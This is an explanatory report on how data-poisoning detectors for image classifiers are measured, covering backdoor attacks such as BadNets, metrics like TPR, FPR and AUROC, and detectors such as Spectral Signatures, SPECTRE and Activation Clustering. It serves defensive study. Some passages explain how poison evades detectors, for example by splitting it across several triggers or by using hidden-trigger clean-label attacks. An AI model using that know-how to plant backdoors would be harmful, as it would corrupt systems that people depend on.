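# Measuring how well data-poisoning detectors work across a suite of attacks

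## What is data poisoning, and what does a detector look for?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. An image classifier, for instance, starts as a network with arbitrary numerical weights. A training procedure feeds it a training set of thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "dog" or "truck", and adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Anyone who can add examples to the training set or alter existing ones can influence the finished model without modifying the model directly. A poisoning detector is a program that searches the training set for the attacker's examples.

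*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes how developers now gather data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web because models need more of it than people can curate by hand. An attacker may therefore only need to post corrupted files and wait for a crawler to collect them. Attackers can reach spam filters and chatbots more directly, since these systems take in data that strangers send them.

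A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. All other examples are clean samples. The poison rate is the fraction of the training set that is poisoned, so 500 poisoned pictures in a set of 50,000 give a poison rate of 1%.

### What attackers are after

Most research on detectors concerns backdoors. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's answer when a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in the input, and leaves its behaviour on other inputs alone. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the best-known example from a dataset of 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. They made copies of stop-sign pictures with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a model on the mixture. The model classified just over 90% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit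 signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned pictures, a difference too small for a routine check to catch. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a tester who broke the figures down by class might have noticed. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

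Some attackers care about one input only: a particular photograph that the model should get wrong, and that the attacker will not alter when the time comes. The method that Goldblum and colleagues describe first is the feature collision, which they credit to Shafahi and colleagues (2018). The attacker picks the target picture $x_t$ and a base class into which it should wrongly fall, takes an ordinary picture $x_b$ from that class, and searches for a new picture that solves

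$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - x_b\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ gives the latent representation of a picture, the list of numbers that encodes it in one of a neural network's inner layers. The first term moves the new picture's representation towards the target's. The second, with weight $\beta$, keeps the new picture looking like the one it started from. With enough such pictures in the training set, the network learns to assign the region around the target, including the target itself, to the base class. The attack works well when the victim takes a standard public network and retrains only its last part, because the attacker can then compute $f$ in advance. It is unreliable when the attacker has to guess the victim's network and training settings.

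The crudest aim is general damage. Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns which words mark a message as spam. The attacker sends messages that are plainly spam but full of words from legitimate mail. Once the filter has learned from them, it gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Damage on this scale shows up in any ordinary accuracy test, but a backdoor or the misclassification of one chosen picture does not.

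Attacks with the same goal can treat labels differently. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that its poisoned samples carry a wrong label. Label flipping is a dirty-label attack that changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, such as the feature collision, each poisoned picture still looks like a member of its labelled class, so its label is correct. Clean labels matter to an attacker when somebody else labels the data, or when a person might inspect it and notice stop signs labelled as speed limits.

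A clean-label backdoor takes extra work because the network can ignore the trigger. If a truck with a trigger on it is labelled "truck", the network can learn the label from the truck alone. According to the survey, Turner and colleagues (2019) got around this by distorting pictures of the target class to make them harder to learn before adding the trigger. Such an attack can use only pictures from the target class, which limits the poison rate. Correctly labelled pictures can still look unnatural, and Goldblum and colleagues criticize many attacks in this family for allowing visible changes.

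### One attack from start to finish

Much of the research on backdoor detectors uses two collections of small images. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has images of 43 types of road sign. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares a range of detectors on a version with 39,211 training images and 12,630 test images.

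Qi and colleagues ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.3%, or 150 of the 50,000 training pictures. The attacker puts a small patch of pixels on each of the 150 and changes its label to the target class. If the target class is "airplane", a patched picture of a dog or a ship is labeled "airplane" in the training set.

The developer, unaware of the poisoning, trains a standard network in the usual way. In the clean samples, shapes and colours predict the label. In the 150 poisoned samples, they suggest a different class, and only the patch predicts the label "airplane". A patch is easy for a network to learn, so the network also learns to associate it with "airplane".

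The developer then tests the poisoned model, which gets 93.8% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 94.1% for a model trained on the untouched data. Qi and colleagues set aside 2,000 test pictures for the defender and evaluated on the remaining 8,000, so the 0.3-point difference is about 24 pictures. That result would give the developer no reason to delay the release. The attacker then adds the patch to a new picture of a frog, and the model answers "airplane". In the experiment, the model gave the attacker's answer on 100% of pictures with the patch in each of three runs.

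Those last two figures have names. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test inputs. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor with target class $t$, Qi and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[\,F(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\,\big]$$

where $F$ is the model's answer, $T(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, and $y$ is its true class. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out pictures that already belong to the target class, because an airplane with a patch that the model calls an airplane proves nothing. A good backdoor, from the attacker's side, combines a high ASR with a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model. Gu and colleagues reported some of their results the other way up, as an error rate measured against the attacker's labels, so a low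 "error" on triggered pictures in their digit experiments means that the attack worked.

Poison rates can also mislead, because some attacks enlarge the training set and others don't. Qi and colleagues alter pictures in place, so the training set stays the same size. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added poisoned copies. If the copies equal 10% of the original set, they make up one eleventh of the enlarged set, or about 9.1%.

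### Who controls what

All this rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can each do. In the usual one, which Qi and colleagues adopt, the attacker can manipulate a limited part of the training set but has no control over the training or the setting in which the model runs. Qi and colleagues allow the attacker to manipulate up to half of the training set, though the attacks in their main comparison poison between 0.3% and 5%. The attacker may also know the design of the network, the training procedure and the defences the victim might use. This knowledge makes it possible to design an attack against a particular detector.

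In BadNets, Gu and colleagues instead assume that the attacker trains the model, which the victim either pays an outside firm to produce or downloads. This attacker can change the training settings or set the network's weights by hand, and for some of the digit attacks the researchers had to adjust the settings before training would converge. A detector of poisoned training samples is no help to this victim, who receives a finished model and may never see its training data. The attack entered the study of data poisoning because, as Goldblum and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker can plant backdoors of this kind with far fewer poisoned samples and no access to the training.

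The defender has the complete dataset and can train any number of models on it, but does not know which samples are poisoned, or whether any are. Many detectors also require a small set of trusted clean samples. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call such a set a standard assumption in the literature. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues use 250 to 2,000 images, too few to train an accurate model. They suggest that a defender could take and label their own photographs. In their experiments, though, the trusted images come from CIFAR-10's own test set, so they resemble the data being inspected about as closely as possible. A defender's own photographs would probably resemble it less.

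### The two parts of a detector

Qi and colleagues split a detector into a characteristic function and a decision function. The characteristic function takes a sample with its label and returns a score, which may be one number or a list of numbers. The decision function turns the score into a flag, which is 1 for "poisoned" and 0 for "clean".

One simple detector, which Goldblum and colleagues attribute to Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), measures how far each data point lies from the centre of its class and discards those that lie too far away. The distance is the score, and the maximum allowed distance sets the rule. Distances between raw pixels are not very informative for photographs, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so many detectors compute their scores from latent representations. Several detectors use a more elaborate rule. They first work out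 which class the attacker is targeting, then flag samples only in that class, so they don't flag clean samples in other classes.

A detector can therefore fail in two ways. Its scores may be so similar for poisoned and clean samples that no rule can separate them well, or the scores may separate the two well but the rule sets the cutoff in the wrong place. Moving the cutoff usually raises or lowers the true positive rate (the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags) and the false positive rate (the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake) together.

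### Three tasks called detection

What follows is mainly about finding poisoned samples in a training set. This is also the most flexible form of detection, as Qi and colleagues argue, because a developer can use the cleansed data to train any model by any method. But researchers also use "detection" for two other tasks.

Some detectors work while the model is in use, checking inputs that may contain a trigger. STRIP (Gao et al., 2019) mixes the input with other, harmless pictures and checks how often the model's answer changes. If it hardly ever changes, something small in the input is probably determining the answer. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that find several objects in one picture. Its method, TRACE, varies the foreground and background of each input and measures how much the model's confidence in each object changes.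 A detector at this stage has no training set to search and often has to decide quickly.

The remaining task is to judge a finished model as a whole. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) computes, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign images from other classes to it. A class that needs an unusually small change has probably been given a trigger. *DeBackdoor* (2025) is for a developer who has one finished model and a few clean samples, but no triggered inputs to learn from and no other backdoored models for comparison. It searches through candidate triggers, and if one works, the developer can declare the model compromised.

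Papers use terms differently, which can cause mistakes. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) classes the screening of both training data and test inputs as data-level defence, as distinct from model-level defence. Abad and colleagues use "malicious sample detection" only for detection in the training set. The TRACE paper also uses "poisoned samples" for test images that contain a trigger, which this report calls triggered inputs.

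Suppose three detectors each have a detection rate of 90%. The first checks training data, and finds 135 of the 150 poisoned pictures in the CIFAR-10 example, leaving 15 in the training set. The second looks for triggered inputs, and misses one in ten attempts to use the backdoor. The third judges whole models, and recognises nine in ten compromised models, but its rate gives no information about any single sample. The three rates measure different things, so ranking them makes no sense. A false alarm also has a different effect in each case, since the first detector would discard a clean training picture, the second would block a legitimate input, and the third would reject a sound model. Some attacks cannot be used to test every kind of detector. For example, an attack that makes a model misclassify one unaltered photograph has no trigger for an input detector to find.

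Readers also can't tell from a method's name alone which task a figure belongs to. STRIP's inventors built it to check inputs to a working model, but Qi and colleagues adapted it to screen training sets, using a new decision rule that flags about 10% of clean samples. They also adapted SentiNet, which locates the part of a picture that determines the model's answer, and set its rule to flag 5% of clean samples. A rate for STRIP on the CIFAR-10 training set therefore comes from a different experiment than a rate on a stream of incoming pictures.

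## How is a detection rate calculated?

Researchers who test a detector plant the poison themselves, so they know the truth about every sample and can count the detector's mistakes. Take SentiNet's run against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned pictures among 50,000. The rates that Qi and colleagues report for it work out to roughly these counts:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
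| Flagged | 150 | 2,492 | 2,642 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 47,358 | 47,358 |
| Total | 150 | 49,850 | 50,000 |

The flagged samples consist of true positives (TP), which are poisoned, and false positives (FP), which are clean. The unflagged ones consist of false negatives (FN), which are poisoned, and true negatives (TN), which are clean. Three rates follow from the four counts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

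SentiNet flagged all 150 poisoned examples, so its true positive rate, or detection rate, is 100%. It also flagged 2,492 of the 49,850 clean examples, a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, is 150/2,642, or 5.7%.

Many papers call the TPR "recall" and combine it with precision in the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

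F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, and for SentiNet it is 0.11. SentiNet's accuracy, the share of all samples it sorts correctly, is 95% for the same run. A detector that never flags anything would score 99.7%, because 99.7% of the samples are clean.

Published error rates do not always use the usual denominator. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) reports a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 0.02 each for its detector, but both are shares of the whole dataset. The paper's random baseline shows this. It flags a random tenth of a dataset that is 10% poison, so it misses nine tenths of the poison, and the paper lists its false negative rate as 0.09. The detector's own average before rounding is 0.022, which is 22% of the poison. Its detection rate is therefore about 78%, not the 98% a reader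 would infer from the usual definition of the false negative rate as 1 − TPR. On a dataset of emails, it missed more than half of the poison.

Detection rates averaged over repeated runs should be reported with a measure of spread, because the mean can be far from the result of every run. Against SIG, a clean-label attack, SentiNet had a mean detection rate of 34.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.1 points. Three percentages can only have that mean and standard deviation if one run caught nearly everything and the other two caught almost nothing.

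### Moving the threshold

Loosening a detector's threshold can only add flags, so neither the TPR nor the FPR can fall. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, show this with a detector that flags a sample if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is below a set threshold. With thresholds between 3 and 5, it separated poisoned and clean pictures perfectly on both of their main datasets. Above 5, it still caught the poison but flagged more and more clean pictures, and below 3 it began to miss poison. For their main comparison, they gave each detector the settings with the best accuracy, which they could find because they knew which samples were poisoned. A defender has to choose the threshold without knowing this, so the perfect scores in that comparison show what the detector can do when its threshold is well chosen.

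One way to avoid the choice is to try every threshold and plot the TPR against the FPR. The result is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it, the AUROC, condenses the curve into one number:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}) = \Pr[\,s(x_{\text{poisoned}}) > s(x_{\text{clean}})\,]$$

Here $s$ is the score, and a higher score means a sample is more suspicious. The two samples are drawn at random, one from each group, and a tie counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

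AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including ones that no defender would accept, so it doesn't show which detector is better at the rate a particular defender can tolerate. Suppose detector A scores 60% of the poisoned samples above every clean one and ranks the other 40% at random among the clean ones, for an AUROC of 0.80. Detector B spreads all the poisoned samples evenly among the top-scoring tenth of the clean ones, for an AUROC of 0.95. If the defender of the CIFAR-10 set tolerates an FPR of 0.1%, or about 50 lost clean pictures, A catches 90 of the 150 poisoned pictures and B catches one or two. If the defender tolerates an FPR of 10%, B catches all 150 and A about 96.

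*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument for membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Like a poisoning detector, such an attack computes a score and applies a threshold. One simple attack guesses "member" when the model fits the example well. On a CIFAR-10 model, it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, clearly better than guessing. Yet its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. The attack was good at recognising non-members but could not identify a member with confidence. The paper therefore recommends reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low-FPR end.

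Their reasoning applies only partly to poisoning. A privacy attack that exposes a few people with certainty has succeeded even if it misses everyone else, but a poisoning detector that finds a handful of samples with certainty and misses the rest has probably achieved nothing. The defender therefore needs a high TPR at a low FPR, and the FPR needs to be low because poison is rare.

### Rare poison and the base rate

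TPR and FPR each describe one group of samples, so neither changes when the groups change in size. Carlini and colleagues prefer them to precision for this reason, since the true proportion of members is often unknown. The price is that a TPR and an FPR on their own don't tell a defender how many of the flags to believe. For that one also needs the poison rate $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

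When $\pi$ is small, even a small fraction of the clean samples outnumbers all the poisoned ones. The table shows the precision of a detector that catches every poisoned sample, at the 0.3% poison rate of the CIFAR-10 example and in two test sets with much higher poison rates.

| FPR | Clean pictures flagged in the CIFAR-10 example | Precision at 0.3% poison | Precision at 20% poison | Precision at 50% poison |
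|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,985 | 2.9% | 71% | 91% |
| 5% | 2,492 | 5.7% | 83% | 95% |
| 1% | 498 | 23% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 75% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The row for 1% is also close to a real result. Confusion Training, the detector Qi and colleagues propose, caught all the BadNets poison on CIFAR-10 with an average FPR of 1.0%, yet more than three quarters of its flags were wrong. As a rule of thumb, for half the flags to be right, the FPR can't be much higher than the poison rate.

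The same problem arises in computer intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. A detector that recognises all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 produces about 10 false alarms a day, so about 66% of its alarms are genuine. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 instead, it produces about 1,000 a day, and only 2% of its alarms are genuine. The detection rate has much less effect on this share. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the genuine share only from 66% to 58%. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the test alone and forgetting how rare the event is.

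The percentage of clean samples in the dataset after a detector has run is useless for judging the detector, because so few samples are poisoned that the percentage will be high whatever the detector did. In the CIFAR-10 example, a detector that finds nothing leaves a dataset that is 99.7% clean, but the 150 poisoned pictures in it are enough to implant the backdoor.

An artificially balanced test set makes the same detector look much more precise. With 150 poisoned and 150 clean pictures, an FPR of 5% means seven or eight false flags, and precision rises from 5.7% to 95%. A test set with 20% poison still raises precision substantially. Gulciftci and Gursoy used that rate to have enough poisoned samples to measure. One of their detectors, which compares the most common label among a sample's nearest neighbours with that in a wider neighbourhood, had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.545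 on handwritten digits, which implies an FPR of about 21%. With the same recall and FPR at 0.3% poison, the precision would be 1.4%.

When a paper gives only precision and recall, readers have to do this conversion themselves, and they can't if the proportion of positives is missing. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) found that studies of these attacks reported accuracy, precision and recall for members but not how the attacks treated non-members. The attacks had high false alarm rates, which matters most in practice because most candidates are non-members.

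### Budgets fixed in advance

Qi and colleagues set the FPR at 5% for SentiNet and about 10% for STRIP, so these FPRs aren't evidence for or against either detector. Fixing the FPR is good practice for a comparison if all the detectors get the same value, but the TPRs for SentiNet and STRIP aren't directly comparable because they were measured at different FPRs.

To set the FPR at 5%, for example, a defender can score trusted clean samples and place the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed. Müller and colleagues tested an earlier outlier detector by Paudice and colleagues that works this way, with thresholds that should have flagged 1% or 5% of clean data. On one dataset of digits, it wrongly flagged about 14% of the clean samples. Very low FPRs are also hard to set accurately with few trusted samples. With 2,000 clean samples, a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% depends on the two highest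 scores.

Other detectors discard a preset number of samples. Spectral Signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) ranks the samples in each class by how far they stand out in latent representation and removes those at the top. In the BadNets run on CIFAR-10, it caught all the poisoned pictures with an FPR of 4.2%. This is consistent with a rule of removing 225 pictures, one and a half times the number poisoned, from each of the ten classes. That rule would remove 2,250 pictures in total, including the 150 poisoned ones, and the other 2,100 make up 4.2% of the clean pictures. Against another backdoor attack, Trojan, the detection rate fell to 18.0%, while the FPR rose only to 4.5%. Someone looking only at the FPR would hardly notice this failure, because the detector discarded the same number of pictures as before, with clean ones replacing the poisoned ones it missed.

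A preset budget also limits the detection rate. A detector that discards 1% of a dataset with 5% poison can't catch more than a fifth of the poison. With a large budget, even random removal catches some poison, since discarding half the data at random removes half the poison on average. Against the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures caught 87.2% of the poison with an FPR of 48.0%. That 87.2% should be compared with the roughly 50% that randomly removing the same amount of data would catch.

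Only the attacker and the evaluator know how many samples are poisoned, so a developer would have to guess that number to discard one and a half times as many. If a developer assumed a poison rate of 1% when it was really 0.3%, the same rule would discard 7,500 pictures. If the developer assumed too low a rate, the rule would be bound to leave poison behind. Müller and colleagues reject one earlier defence as infeasible because it needs the true poison rate. Their own detector sorts the samples by how probable the model finds their labels, and cuts the list where that probability rises fastest. On datasets with 10% poison, it flagged 9.2% of samples on average. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the detector wrongly flagged nearly as many clean samples as it missed poisoned ones.

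### Runs on unpoisoned data

A developer who screens every dataset will presumably screen many that nobody has attacked. On those, the TPR is undefined and every flag is an error, so only the FPR can be measured. The FPR on clean data can differ from the FPR under attack. On the GTSRB road signs, Confusion Training flagged no clean pictures in the BadNets runs. With no poison in the data, it flagged 3.3%, or about 1,300 pictures. A likely reason is that a rule for finding the most suspicious group selects the poisoned pictures if there are any, and otherwise selects harmless ones.

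Müller and colleagues ran their detector on seven unpoisoned datasets, and it discarded between 0.9% and 2.8% of each. Their rule is likely to discard some clean data, because a sorted list of probabilities has a steepest rise somewhere even when all the labels are right. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95.

Unpoisoned runs can also reveal a detector whose performance varies by dataset. Qi and colleagues include one that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequency patterns, without using a model trained on the poisoned data. It flagged 0.8% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images and 34.4% of unpoisoned GTSRB images. Its 100% detection rate against BadNets on GTSRB is less impressive given that it flags about a third of the road signs even when there is no attack.

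For detectors with a preset budget, the evaluator must also choose how many poisoned samples to assume in the control. The true number is zero, and a detector given that number would discard nothing and get a perfect score. Spectral Signatures discarded 15.0% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, exactly what its rule gives for an assumed poison rate of 1%, so this figure also reflects the budget more than the detector.

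Unlearnable datasets are an unusual case because a detector's false positive rate can only be measured on other, clean datasets. Someone has slightly altered every picture in an unlearnable dataset so that models trained on it fail on normal pictures, often to keep personal photographs from being useful. With no clean samples inside the dataset, the detector can only judge it as a whole. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) does this by training a very simple network on the dataset. A linear network could fit at most 49% of the labels in three clean image collections, but it classified 49,963 of 50,000 pictures correctly in a poisoned CIFAR-10. The paper's suggested cutoff of 70% leaves a wide margin, but three clean collections are far too few to estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag a clean dataset.

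### What a false alarm costs

False positives may do little harm if the developer drops whatever the detector flags. When Qi and colleagues gave Confusion Training only 250 trusted pictures, its FPR on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21.4%. Models trained on the remaining pictures still had an accuracy above 91%, against about 94% without filtering. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures, the FPR was 0.1%, and losing about 1,300 pictures made no visible difference to accuracy. They conclude that large datasets may tolerate a high FPR. At such a rate, a precision of 6% is not a serious problem, because the defender doesn't need to rely on any individual flag being correct.

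Accuracy depends partly on which samples a detector discards. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, STRIP discarded 10.3% of the pictures and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.8%. Activation Clustering discarded only 3.5%, but accuracy fell further, to 91.6%, probably because it removes samples only from classes it suspects. If the roughly 1,750 pictures it discarded all came from one class, that class lost over a third of its examples. The overall FPR doesn't show how such losses are spread across classes. A detector could discard all 200 pictures of a rare class in a set of 50,000 and still have an FPR of only 0.4%. Detectors that search for outliers are also most likely to flag rare samples.

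The calculation changes again when people review the flagged samples. To find the 150 poisoned pictures among SentiNet's flags, someone would have to look at 2,642 pictures, which would take more than seven hours at ten seconds each. The same FPR on ImageNet would mean about 65,000 clean pictures and 180 hours. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on this for intrusion detection, but research on operators of power stations and paper mills led him to expect that most people would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. One remedy, which Müller and colleagues suggest for their own detector, is to show a human expert the most suspicious samples first. The expert can stop when the poisoned samples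 seem to run out, so the precision among the first few hundred samples matters most.

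## What signals do detectors use to tell poisoned samples from clean ones?

A model with a backdoor classifies a real airplane by its wings and tail, but classifies a frog with a patch as an airplane because of the patch. Most detectors look for signs of this difference in the latent representations, the model's predictions, or how easily a model learns each sample. Each method assumes something about how poisoned samples behave, and it can fail when an attack violates that assumption.

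The main methods date from 2018 to 2023, but newer papers still build on and test against them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reworks one of the oldest, Spectral Signatures, for models of program code. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same method to test whether a new attack can evade detection.

### Directions in which a class varies too much

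Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way. They then go through the classes one at a time. For each sample labelled "airplane", say, they record the latent representation $R(x_i)$ and subtract the class average $\bar R$, so that the class is centred on zero. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most. A sample's score is its squared distance from the centre along that direction:

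$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The detector removes the samples with the highest scores, and the developer trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, so that each picture was a point on a plane. A class contains eight clean pictures, two at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two poisoned pictures at (5, 0). The average of all ten is (1, 0). The points vary most from left to right, mainly because of the poisoned pair, so $v$ is the horizontal direction. Both poisoned pictures are 4 units from the average and score 16, while the clean pictures score 0 or 4. If the detector removes 1.5 times as many pictures as the attacker poisoned, it removes three pictures, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

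The method assumes that the trigger causes more variation within the class than anything else does. This is not true of raw pixels, and Tran and colleagues found that the method failed on them. The assumption is more plausible for latent representations, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so amplifying it can help the network fit the training data. In one experiment, they added airplanes with a single altered pixel to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10. The largest singular value, which measures the variation along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

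They also prove a condition under which the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned representations in every direction. The top direction separates the two groups, except for a small fraction of each, if their averages $\mu$ are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

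If 5% of the class is poisoned, the condition requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 1%, it requires about 24, because a handful of samples adds little to the variation of the whole class. Meeting the condition guarantees success, but the method can also work without it. In the example with ten pictures, the squared distance is 25, below the required 30, yet the method finds both poisoned pictures.

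The method fails if the clean pictures move to (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), again with two at each point, and the poisoned pair stays at (5, 0). The class now varies most from top to bottom, so $v$ is vertical. Each clean picture scores 9 and each poisoned picture scores 0, so the detector removes three clean pictures and keeps both poisoned ones, even though the poisoned pair is as far from the clean average as before.

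*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found something similar with real pictures by varying the number of CIFAR-10 pictures with a one-pixel trigger. The attack started to work at around 64 poisoned pictures, but Spectral Signatures became unreliable below about 256. Between those numbers, Spectral Signatures discarded clean pictures and kept poisoned ones, and the backdoor worked better on the new model than if the developer had done nothing. An attacker can also divide the poisoned samples among several triggers, each of which adds variation in its own direction, but Spectral Signatures looks at only one direction.

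In other cases, no direction separates poisoned samples from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack whose poisoned pictures have nearly the same representations as clean pictures of the target class. For most pairs of classes, Spectral Signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures among 800, even though it was allowed to discard 135 pictures.

SPECTRE, the detector that Hayase and colleagues propose, corrects for the ordinary variation of clean pictures before it looks for outliers. If the developer knew how much the clean pictures varied in each direction, they could rescale the representations to make that variation equal in all directions, which is called whitening. In the stretched example, whitening divides the vertical coordinates by 3. This returns every point to its position in the first example, so the poisoned pair has the highest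 scores again.

The developer doesn't know which pictures are clean. Whitening with the variation of the whole class would defeat the purpose, because the class, poison included, would then vary equally in every direction and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE instead estimates the variation of the clean pictures with a robust estimator, a statistical method that limits how far a small corrupted part of the data can distort the result. The estimator is guaranteed to be accurate if the clean representations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and there are enough of them. CIFAR-10 has too few, since each class has 5,000 clean pictures and each representation in these experiments had 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to fewer dimensions. Keeping too few may lose the direction that separates the poison, while keeping too many includes directions in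 which clean pictures have extreme values, which mislead the estimator. Hayase and colleagues use a separate algorithm to choose the number, after finding that a moderate choice of 60 could fail completely.

SPECTRE then scores the whitened representations $\tilde h_i$ with a formula adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert \tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

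Here $\tilde\Sigma$ describes how the whitened class varies, and would be close to the identity matrix $I$ without poison. $Q$ gives more weight to directions with excess variation, and $\alpha$ controls how much more. At $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally, and the score is a sample's squared distance from the centre divided by the number of dimensions. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in Spectral Signatures.

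An intermediate $\alpha$ works better when the attacker uses more than one trigger. In a test with 250 poisoned pictures and two triggers, removing the highest-scoring samples left 69 poisoned pictures at $\alpha = 0$, 97 when the score used only the top direction, and 30 at $\alpha = 4$, the value Hayase and colleagues use throughout. They call this a 5% attack because 250 is 5% of the 5,000 clean pictures in the target class, but the poisoned pictures make up about 0.5% of the whole training set.

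SPECTRE can still fail if the clean pictures in a class are far from Gaussian, for example because they form several distinct groups. It also relies on the more basic assumption that the network represents poisoned and clean samples differently. Qi and colleagues found that this difference can be hard to see at low poison rates and varies with the dataset and the network.

### Two groups under one label

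Activation Clustering looks for poisoned samples as a separate group within a class. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record the outputs of its last hidden layer. They reduce the number of dimensions in these outputs because distances are less informative in high dimensions. They then use k-means to split each class into two clusters, chosen to keep samples as close as possible to their cluster's centre.

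The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so a second step has to decide whether either of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three rules:

- Relative size. In their experiments, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned samples formed a smaller cluster of their own. A developer who believes that an attacker can poison at most 10% of a class would suspect any cluster below that size.
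- Silhouette score. This measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that the class really does consist of two groups, and the developer suspects the smaller one. Chen and colleagues found a cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15 reasonable on their three datasets.
- Reclassification. The developer trains a new model without one cluster and uses it to classify the pictures in that cluster. If they are genuine airplanes, the model will mostly call them airplanes. If they are frogs with a patch, a model that has never seen the patch will mostly call them frogs.

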